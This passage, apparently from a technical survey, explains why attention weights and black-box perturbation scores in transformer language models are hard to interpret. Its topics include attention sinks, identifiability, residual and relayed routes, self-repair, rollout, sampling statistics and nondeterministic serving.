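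Zhang and colleagues then edited the keys of these tokens so that they no longer attracted the extra attention. The freed attention went back to the text sink, the models' accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first token of the answer barely moved. This fits the deletion formula. Rescaling distributes the freed attention in proportion to the existing weights, so most of it goes to the text sink, whose value vector is similar to theirs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models, discarding the visual sinks changed no answers on the benchmark. A perturbation score near zero would correctly describe their effect on the answers, but a reader who mistook it for an attention weight would miss the most attended tokens in the image.

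### Sinks that shape the output

A value vector with a small norm can still make up much of a head's output if its attention weight is large and the other contributions are small. In the same four models, the norm of the text sink's contribution was 38% to 66% of the norm of the whole output.

Gu and colleagues describe sinks as storing surplus attention without contributing to the value computation. Cunningham and Cirone dispute this. They shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the model's predictions got steadily worse as the vector approached zero. If the sink only stored surplus attention, shrinking its value vector should hardly affect the predictions.

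Their explanation is that the sink cancels noise. A head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, whose value vectors tend to point in similar directions, so their contributions add up. The sink's value vector points slightly the other way, with an average cosine of about −0.2 to the other tokens' vectors. Mudarisov and colleagues found median cosines of −0.1 to −0.2 in all five of their models. In the head that Cunningham and Cirone plotted, the output was shortest at a sink weight well below 1. This suggests cancellation, because a sink that only diluted the other values would shorten the output most at a weight of 1. The shrinking experiment is good evidence that the sink's value matters, but weaker evidence for why, because it changed 29 layers at once.

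Gemma-4 is the clearest exception to the idea of an empty sink. Most of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and a large image in the prompt leaves the text sink outside the question's window. In these layers, a few image tokens receive 63% to 81% of the attention within the image. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window, attention to the strongest image token fell three- to fivefold, and 37% to 49% of the question's attention moved to the text before the image. The image tokens seem to substitute for text that the head cannot attend to.

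Unlike ordinary sinks, these tokens have value vectors of normal length. Their contribution was 1.00 to 1.20 times as long as the head's full output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. Removing it greatly changed the output's direction, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.02 to 0.67 with the original. Evidence from the models' answers is less clear. Editing the keys changed Gemma-4-12B's output probabilities substantially on one benchmark and hardly at all on another, and Zhang and colleagues have not determined why. The edit also left most of the attention on these tokens in place, so it was a poor test of what happens without them.

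An attention map looks much the same whether a sink adds almost nothing to the head's output or dominates it, because the two cases differ in their value vectors, which the map does not show.

### Different weights with the same output

A head's output may not be enough to work out its attention weights, even when every value vector is known. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call the weights identifiable if the output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are generally not identifiable when the sequence is longer than the head dimension (the number of entries in each value vector before multiplication by $W_O$).

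The proof is by counting equations. Suppose a head of dimension $d_v$ reads $n$ tokens, so there are $n$ unknown weights. The output gives at most $d_v$ independent equations, and the weights must sum to 1, which gives one more. If $n > d_v + 1$, these equations have a null space of dimension at least $n - d_v - 1$, so the weights can change in at least that many independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

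The three-token head has dimension 1, which leaves one direction in which the weights can change without changing the output. For every 6 units of weight the first token loses, the second gains 5 and the third gains 1. A tenth of that shift changes the weights from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15. The output is still $0.30 + 0.75 + 1.95 = 3$, although the first token now has the smallest weight. With 500 tokens and a head dimension of 128, there are at least 371 such independent directions.

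This result is about a single output, whereas a perturbation experiment collects several. With the alternative weights, deleting the second token would have an effect of −6 instead of −0.67, so an observer of the head could distinguish the two sets of weights. But Brunner and colleagues assume that the observer knows the value vectors and the head's output, which is far more than an API caller knows.

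In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the proof leaves out how a head produces its weights. The weights come from dot products of queries and keys, so the full table of scores for all reading positions cannot have a rank (the largest number of linearly independent rows) greater than the number of entries in a key vector. The head therefore cannot produce alternative weights that would need scores of a higher rank.

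To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews and built 1,000 sets of alternative weights for each sampled review of 66 to 128 tokens. Every set required a rank equal to the number of tokens, but the head could reach only 64. The test shows that the usual way of constructing alternatives produces weights the head could not have computed, but not that the true weights are unique, because the alternatives were random and random tables almost always have full rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues claim only that shorter keys make the weights "more identifiable". They also tried a design with longer value vectors, which kept the weights identifiable for up to about 380 tokens without a general loss of accuracy on ten classification datasets.

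### Effective attention and its critics

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no influence on the output. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the value vectors after multiplication by $W_O$. Effective attention is the row of weights minus its projection onto the null space of $T$, which here means all changes to the weights that leave the output the same, whether or not the weights still sum to 1. It is the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean norm that still produces the head's output.

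In tests on BERT, an earlier language model whose heads have dimension 64, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens. For longer texts, the correlation between them fell as length increased. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked strongly at the separator tokens that mark the ends of text segments, but effective attention did not. Gradients in an earlier study of BERT had already suggested that attention to separators does nothing.

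The corrected numbers are hard to read as attention, though. For the three-token head, the effective attention weights are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.22. They sum to less than 0.3, and the third token has the largest, although the head gave it only 5% of its attention. In a one-dimensional head, effective weights are always proportional to the values, so the original weights affect them only through the head's output. If some values were negative, some effective weights would be negative too.

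Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that weights must form a probability distribution to be useful as explanations. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only changes that leave both the output and the total weight the same. For the three-token head, it gives weights of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10, which add up to 1, and the second token has the largest weight. Brunner and colleagues had rejected a similar version because it retains components that do not affect the output.

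Efficient attention can be negative, although Naim and Asher also claim to prove that it can't be. For example, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 with values of 0, 1 and 5 give efficient attention of 0.61, 0.47 and −0.08. The error in their proof is in the induction step, which drops one token and then treats the remaining weights as if they still added up to 1. Efficient attention therefore sums to 1 but is not always a probability distribution. Both corrections also start from the raw weights and the value vectors, so only someone who can already read the model's attention can use them.

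## Residual paths and nonlinear layers in a deep model

The deletion formula for a single head assumes that the query and the other tokens' keys and values stay the same. In a deep model, this holds in the first layer at best. From the second layer on, the residual streams at later positions contain information from the edited token, so editing it changes the queries, keys and values there. Later layers then transform the result before it reaches the output.

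### The final token's own path

A language model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. That stream starts as the embedding of the last token, and the feed-forward layers transform it whether or not attention adds anything. After "Hong", for example, a model could predict "Kong" from that token alone. Replacing "Hong" would then give a large perturbation score, even if every head at that position put nearly all its weight on an attention sink that contributes almost nothing.

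*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses "direct effect" to mean a component's effect on the output through the residual stream alone. Only components at the last position can have a direct effect, because those at earlier positions can affect the output only through at least one attention head. The last token also supplies the initial queries at its position, so editing it can change which positions the heads attend to.

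In a chat API, the caller's last word is rarely the last token of the prompt, since the serving software adds markers after it. But every position has the same kind of residual path, so a word's information can stay in its own stream for many layers before an attention head moves it to another position. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, observed this in a ten-layer model that continues number sequences and has no feed-forward layers. They corrupted some of the numbers, then restored the original activations at chosen positions, a technique called activation patching. When they did this at corrupted positions in the first layer, most of the effect came through the residual stream and little through that layer's attention output.

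### Relayed content

Suppose an adjective comes before a comma, and the prompt continues for a while after that. In one layer the comma puts 0.8 of its attention on the adjective. In the next layer the last position puts 0.9 of its attention on the comma and only 0.02 on the adjective. Multiplying the weights along each route gives $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ for the route through the comma and 0.02 for the direct one. Editing the adjective may well change the output a great deal, but it would be a mistake to infer that the last position attends to the adjective. (The products themselves are only a rough guide, because each head also transforms the content that it copies.)

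The number of possible relays is very large. In the earlier example, a model with 40 layers of 32 heads processes a 500-token prompt with the word "not" at position 100. The last position can attend to that word's position directly through any of 1,280 heads. With one stop in between, there are 780 pairs of layers, 1,024 pairs of heads for each, and 399 possible positions for the stop, which gives about 319 million routes. A perturbation score is a single number covering all these routes and the longer ones.

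Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position in BERT, whose tokens can attend in both directions. A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. Yet a simple linear map could identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. The vector at a comma's position can therefore remain recognisable as a comma even when most of what influences it comes from other tokens, so we can learn little about the comma itself from a high attention weight on that position in a late layer.

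Garg and Beck's patching experiments show the relevant information moving, from one layer to the next, away from the positions that originally carried it. In the first layer of their number model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching an uncorrupted position had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the last position. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters followed the same general pattern, though the depth of the reversal depended on the task.

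Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, suggest that models gather information at the punctuation that ends a phrase, because earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones. Their evidence is indirect. In Llama 3.1 8B, newlines, numbers and brackets were among the tokens where one layer most often partly reversed the previous layer's output, which they interpret as a sign of heavy dependence on context.

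### Edits that redirect attention

An edited word can also change how much attention other words receive. The best-studied example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who analysed how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour back from the output to a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps are:

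1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and write the position of the first "John" into the stream. Some of them attend to the first "John" itself and others to the word after it.
2. At the last position, S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy this information.
3. Their output changes the queries of the Name Mover heads, also at the last position, so that these heads avoid both occurrences of "John".
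4. The Name Mover heads attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name to the output.

To test the third step, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition heads' contribution to the Name Movers' queries with their contribution when the sentence contains three different names. The Name Movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

An API user could get a similar result by changing the second "John" to "Peter". The sentence would no longer repeat a name, and "Mary" would lose much of its lead over "John". The second "John" would therefore have a high perturbation score. The S-Inhibition heads attend to it, but the heads that write the answer mostly do not. It affects those heads through their queries.

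Such an effect can be strong. Suppose a Name Mover head attends only to "Mary" and the first "John", with equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If the repeated name lowers the score for the first "John" by 2, the weights become 0.88 for "Mary" and 0.12 for "John". Removing the repetition returns the weight on "Mary" to 0.5, although this head gave the repeated name no weight.

The first "John" also has an indirect effect. The S-Inhibition heads pass on its position without attending to it, because they read that position from the residual stream at the second "John". The circuit therefore both relays information and redirects attention.

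Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on repetition to rule a name out, mentioning Mary twice should make it less likely to answer "Mary". They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.55 to 1.23 logits, and the model scored the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the lead rose slightly to 3.64. A perturbation test would correctly show that the extra "Mary" makes the answer "Mary" less likely, but attention weights could not show this because they are never negative.

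This account covers one task in a small model, and it is incomplete. The circuit alone reproduces 87% of the full model's average lead. But Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 87% of the original lead.

### Thresholds, normalisation and saturation

Information that reaches the last position still passes through nonlinear operations. A unit in a feed-forward layer may respond only above a threshold, for example by computing $\max(0, z-1)$. Two edits that change what attention delivers by the same amount, each lowering $z$ by 0.5, can then affect the unit's output differently. Lowering $z$ from 0.9 to 0.4 has no effect, while lowering it from 2.0 to 1.5 reduces the output by 0.5.

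Garg and Beck measured how far real models depart from linear behaviour. They moved the vector at the last position in steps from its value on the clean prompt to its value on the corrupted one, and compared the change in the output logit with a linear prediction. The prediction was close a quarter of the way along but much worse at the full distance, particularly when the corruption had made the model fail. By the last layer, the error was 6 to 8 times as large for failed examples as for those the model still got right. An API user can only make whole edits, and linear predictions are least reliable for the edits that change the answer.

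Normalisation also changes the size of an effect. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the length of the stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out what happens when an experimenter removes the output of a head in the last layer:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

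Here $S'$ is the factor after the removal, "logit" is the original logit of the correct token, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If the removal shortens the stream by 2%, so $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The shorter stream slightly increases the effect of every remaining contribution, which offsets over a third of the lost contribution.

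The final softmax then converts logits into probabilities. With two candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, a logit lead of $m$ gives the leading token a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The table shows the effect of an edit that lowers the lead by 2.

| | Lead falls from 5 to 3 | Lead falls from 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.993 to 0.953 | 0.731 to 0.269 |
| Fall in log-probability | 0.04 | 1.00 |
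| Fall in log-odds | 2 | 2 |
| Most likely token | Unchanged | Changes |

In the first case the softmax is close to saturation, so changes in the logits barely affect the probability. The same edit scores 11 times as high in the second case if the score uses probability, and 24 times as high if it uses log-probability. A caller who sees only the most likely answer would see no change in the first case and a different answer in the second. None of these differences comes from attention to the edited word.

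Log-odds avoid the problem at this last step, which supports ContextCite's choice of that scale, but they do not correct for thresholds and normalisation deeper in the network.

### Compensation by later layers

Removing part of a model can also make later layers behave differently. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover heads at once, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, had started to copy the name.

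McGrath and colleagues studied the effect systematically in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at the last position with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the original answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout.

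Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models in several families and tested the models on ordinary text. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the removal. By their rough estimate, changes in the final normalisation alone offset about 30% of a head's direct effect.

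Another part of the self-repair came from feed-forward neurons that normally counteract earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a by-product of putting the network into states that no real input produces.

These experiments altered the model's components, not the text, so their figures do not apply directly to edited prompts. After Wang and colleagues disabled the Name Movers, the backup heads could still copy "Mary" from the sentence, but if an API user deletes "Mary", no head can copy it. The 5% figure is therefore no reason to expect a low perturbation score for that word.

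Later layers should respond to a changed stream in the same way whether an edited prompt or a disabled head changed it. Normalisation rescales a shorter stream in both cases, and a neuron that counteracts a signal has less to counteract when the signal is weaker. Neither the 70% nor the 30% measures how much of an input edit's effect these responses hide.

Garg and Beck's work is closer to the API user's situation because they corrupted the input itself. They describe recovery from damaged input as related to self-repair but distinct from it. They trained their number model only on intact sequences, but it still gave the right continuation about half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. The rule in 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, for example, is clear without the 6. In their tests on pretrained models, they left the answer options and the words containing the answer intact, so the prompts still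 held the needed information. In such cases, as with the redundant ferry sentences, a low perturbation score doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the perturbed word.

Layers also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala and colleagues compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open-weight models. In five of them, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. In models that do, a head may give a word a high weight and copy a long vector from it, but the next layer may cancel part of the result.

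### Adding up the routes

Researchers with access to a model's weights have tried to combine attention from all layers into one number per input token. Adding up the weights on a position does not work well because, as Brunner and colleagues point out, the position may hold a different mixture of words in each layer. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, that instead trace paths through the layers.

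Rollout first averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer, which gives a matrix $\bar{A}^{\ell}$ with one row for each reading position. It then mixes this matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to image classifiers, gives the mixing step as

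$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{\ell} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L}\cdots\hat{A}^{2}\hat{A}^{1} .$$

Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities. For each input token, it computes the largest flow between that token and the chosen position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route.

The comma example shows how much the method matters. Suppose the model has only these two layers, with one head each. In the first layer, the comma puts its remaining 0.2 of attention weight on itself, and the adjective and the last token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the last token puts its remaining 0.08 on itself.

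| Method | Adjective | Comma | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer weights | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Product of weights, no residual stream | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Rollout | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The comma scores highest under the second-layer weights, the adjective under the plain product, and the last token under rollout and flow. Rollout reduces the adjective's share from 0.74 to 0.19 only because it assumes that half of every vector comes from the residual stream. The true proportion depends on the vectors' lengths and directions, which rollout does not use.

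*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that rollout also assumes tokens combine linearly in proportion to their attention weights. This leaves out the value vectors and feed-forward layers. Averaging the heads treats a Name Mover head and a head that attends only to a sink as equally important. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as describing the propagation model it assumes, not exactly how the hidden states evolve.

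Rollout also doesn't depend on which output someone wants to explain. In the sentence about Mary and John, it gives the second "John" the same positive score for both outputs, although that word favours "Mary" and counts against "John".

Even so, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* found that rollout and flow both agreed better than raw attention with gradients and with blank-out scores, a kind of perturbation score. Rollout did worse when *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to models that generate text. On a question-answering dataset, its average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention inside the model and measures the effect on the output. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, and they note that rollout was designed for classifiers. They considered flow too computationally demanding to run on large language models.

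Value zeroing replaces a token's value vector with zeros, leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged, and measures what changes. It accounts for the content that heads copy. If the model then runs on to the output, it also accounts for the nonlinear layers. Cunningham and Cirone used this operation in the removal test described earlier and let each change carry forward into the layers above.

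Value zeroing measures only the effect a token has through what other positions copy from it. The token's key stays in place, so it still takes attention away from other tokens, and its own residual stream is unchanged. The method also assigns effects to positions rather than words. In the comma example, measured by the plain product of weights, zeroing the adjective's values in both layers removes 0.74 of what reaches the last position. Zeroing the comma's values removes 0.90, of which 0.72 came from the adjective. The two figures add up to more than 1 because both include that 0.72.

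### Why a head attends where it does

All these methods start from the attention weights and do not explain how the weights arose. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic address that question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They explain attention patterns through pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable properties of the text. They add this information to attribution graphs, diagrams that trace an output back through the features that led to it.

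The idea follows from the formula for the attention score. If the normalised stream at the reading position is a sum of feature vectors $f_a$, and the one at the source position is a sum of feature vectors $g_b$, then the score is a sum over pairs:

$$\frac{q_t^\top k_i}{\sqrt{d}} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \frac{f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_b}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

For a Name Mover head, one negative term might pair "avoid the name at position 4" in the query with "position 4" in the key. Such a breakdown could show that the S-Inhibition signal causes the low weight on the first "John".

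*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) likewise looks for low-dimensional features that one part of a model writes and attention heads later read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) still describes a lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token, and proposes another way to split queries and keys into interpretable parts. All three approaches use the model's internal vectors or matrices, so an API caller cannot apply them to a closed model.

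### What a real effect shows about attention

Suppose a caller replaces one earlier token with another single token, without shifting the rest of the prompt, and the probabilities for the first token of the reply really change. (Later tokens, including any hidden reasoning tokens, could also change because the text before them changed.) Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the residual stream at the edited position. Since only attention moves information between positions in a standard transformer, at least one head at a later position must have read from the edited position.

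That head may have attended from the position of a comma, hundreds of tokens before the end. Its weight on the edited token could still have been small, if the value vector was long or later layers amplified the result. The head may even have copied nothing useful from the token, whose key alone could have changed the output by drawing attention away from other words. Distinguishing these cases requires access to the model's internals, for example to block attention along chosen routes. The caller already knew that every head that can attend to the token gives it some weight. From the experiment, the caller also learns that at least one attention route from the token affects the output, but not which route or how large its weights are.

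## Sampling noise, hidden reasoning and changes in the served model

The previous sections treated perturbation scores as exact, but an API caller has to estimate them from replies that can vary even when the prompt stays the same. If the answer changes after an edit to the prompt, the cause may be the edit, random token sampling, small numerical differences in the computation, or a change the provider made to the model between calls. A reasoning model also samples a long text before it answers, and the caller may never see that text.

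### How many samples a score needs

Suppose a prompt asks a yes/no question and the model answers "yes" about half the time. If the model answered without reasoning first and the API returned log-probabilities, one call would give the probability of "yes" almost exactly. Otherwise the caller has to send the prompt repeatedly and count. With $n$ replies to each of two prompts and a yes-rate near $p$, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

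$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For $p = 0.5$ and 20 samples per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two observed rates is about 0.16, so an edit with no effect would still shift the observed rate by 0.1 or more over half the time.

To choose $n$ in advance, the caller has to decide on the smallest difference $\delta$ worth finding, an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With the customary 5% for false alarms and 80% for power, the formula is

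$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} .$$

| Difference to detect | Samples per prompt | Calls for 50 edited words and a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 98 | 5,000 |
| 0.10 | 392 | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,570 | 80,000 |
| 0.02 | 9,810 | 500,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many calls. A caller can reduce the total by sampling the original prompt more than each edited prompt, since all 50 comparisons use it. With about 6,300 samples of the original prompt and 900 of each edited prompt, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 51,000 calls instead of 80,000. Yes-rates near 50% require the most samples. If an edit lowered the rate from 0.95 to 0.90, about 430 samples per prompt would be enough.

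### Fifty words at once

Testing 50 words at the 5% level yields 2.5 false alarms on average if none of the words has an effect. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each word is tested at the 0.1% level. Keeping 80% power for a difference of 0.05 then takes about 3,400 samples per prompt, or 174,000 calls in total.

The largest scores on such a heat map also tend to be too large. Each observed score is the true effect plus a random error, and a word is more likely to rank highest if its error is in the same direction as its effect. If none of 50 edits had any effect and each prompt got 20 samples, the edit with the highest yes-rate would appear, on average, to raise that rate by about 0.25.

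Keeping only the significant results makes the exaggeration worse. With 20 samples per prompt, a difference must exceed 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level. A true effect of 0.05 passes this test about 6% of the time. When it does, the estimate is at least six times the true effect in magnitude, and in nearly one in five such cases it has the wrong sign.

A caller can avoid selection bias by scoring the selected words on fresh samples. For example, the caller can use a small first pass to pick five words, discard those samples, and test the five again with 1,570 new samples for each prompt, including the baseline. This takes 9,420 calls and doesn't recover any words that the first pass missed.

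### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Longer replies rarely repeat word for word, so counting them does not work. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), which compares whole sets of replies. It treats each word of the prompt as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4 for a few synonyms and substitute each in turn. For "Defendant", these were "Accused", "Respondent" and "Litigant".
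2. Sample replies to the original prompt and to each edited one at temperature 1. The sample code draws 40 per prompt.
3. Convert every reply into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning.
4. Measure the energy distance between the two sets of embeddings.
5. Run a permutation test: pool the embeddings, split them at random into two new sets, and compute the distance again. After 500 such shuffles, the p-value is the share with a distance at least as large as the real one.
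6. Average the distances and the p-values over the synonyms, and over all occurrences of the word.

For $n$ original replies with embeddings $\phi_a$ and $m$ replies to the edited prompt with embeddings $\phi'_b$, the energy distance is

$$E = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{a,b} d(\phi_a,\phi'_b) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} d(\phi_a,\phi_b) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{a,b} d(\phi'_a,\phi'_b),$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. The formula takes the variation between the two sets and subtracts the variation within each. This is a real improvement on comparing single replies, because a prompt whose replies vary widely does not get a high score for that reason alone.

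The subtraction is slightly too small, though, because the sums within each set include each reply's zero distance to itself. With 40 replies in each set, an edit with no effect gets an average score of one twentieth of the typical distance between two replies. The permutation test allows for this, since the shuffled sets have the same bias, but the heat map does not. It colours words by their normalised scores, so it would have dark and light words even if no word mattered.

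The cosine distance also limits what DBSA can detect. If every embedding has length 1, the formula simplifies to the squared distance between the two average embeddings. An edit that makes replies more varied without shifting their average embedding then scores zero, even though Rauba and colleagues wanted a measure that captures more than the average.

They demonstrate the method on two prompts. In a legal contract, the highest-scoring words included "agreement" and "California", while "governed" scored low. In a clinical note about a patient with heart failure, none of the five top words was significant. They conclude that the model is stable, but a non-significant result from a small sample is weak evidence for that. For a yes/no answer near 50%, 40 samples per prompt give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 31 percentage points or more.

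Averaging the p-values makes real effects even harder to detect. Suppose one synonym changes the replies clearly, with a p-value of 0.001, and two others do nothing and get 0.5 each. The average is 0.33, so the word counts as having no significant effect. If three synonyms all have no effect and their tests are independent, the average falls below 0.05 only about once in 1,800 times. The paper describes no correction for testing many words, but this averaging is stricter than a Bonferroni correction for 50 words would be.

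Rauba and colleagues also ranked the words by score for seven models and compared the rankings. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and all pairs fell between −0.07 and 0.44. They take this as evidence that models are sensitive to different words, but noisy scores would also produce low correlations. Running DBSA twice on the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

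### Different answers at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero, where an API still accepts it, removes the random draw. Replies can still vary because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of additions changes from call to call. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip's low-level programs, called kernels, split up their sums. The same batch gives the same result every time, but customers can't control which other requests are in it.

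The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels whose results do not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

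This fix slows the server down. In the lab's speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the approach. It also reports that a single request needing identical results can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. The slowdown gives commercial providers a reason not to offer the fix by default.

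Prefix caching, like batching, can make the output for the same request vary. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds differences caused by caching even when requests are sent one at a time, so that no other traffic can interfere. A server that has recently processed the beginning of a prompt can reuse the stored results and compute only the rest, which also changes how it groups the sums. This could affect perturbation experiments in particular, because the server can reuse the whole of a repeated baseline prompt but only the part of an edited prompt before the edit. The rounding may therefore differ systematically between the two.

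In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied when they ran four open-weight models on four types of chip, repeating each prompt 50 times alongside varying other prompts. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied at all. The variation grew with the batch size. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, so the difference arises because the final softmax saturates near 0 and 1. At a probability of 0.5, a shift of 0.1 in the logit lead changes the probability by 0.025.

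A yes/no answer near 50% is therefore the worst case for rounding as well as for sampling. At temperature zero, a tiny shift in probability can turn every "yes" into "no", and a single comparison would then make the edited word look decisive. The same shift barely matters at temperature 1, where counting replies averages over it. If the shift varies independently from call to call, it adds nothing to the standard error. It biases the comparison, however, if the caller sends all the baseline prompts at a quiet hour and all the edited ones at a busy hour.

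### Missing and truncated log-probabilities

Log-probabilities remove most of the need for repeated sampling, but few endpoints (specific models at specific providers) return them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter and got log-probabilities from 164, or 23%. Each of those 164 returned them for only the top 5 to 20 candidate tokens.

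The short list is most limiting when an edit has a strong effect. Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.9, and an edit pushes it off a list whose last entry has a probability of 0.01. The caller knows only that the answer's log-probability fell by at least 4.5. If two edits both push the answer off the list, the caller cannot tell which had the larger effect. Chauvin and colleagues replace a missing value with the lowest one listed, which would understate the drop in a perturbation score.

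Log-probabilities also fluctuate between identical calls. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log-probabilities of the first output token varied around stable averages. Averaging a few repeated calls smooths out this variation at a tiny fraction of the cost of counting sampled answers.

### Changes behind the endpoint

Averaging does not help if the model changes during the experiment. Suppose a caller collects all the baseline replies on Monday and runs the edited prompts on Tuesday. Overnight, the provider installs an update that raises the yes-rate of every prompt by 0.05. All 50 words then appear to have an effect of 0.05, and collecting more samples makes this false result more statistically significant. If the caller mixes baseline and edited prompts in random order, the update affects both equally.

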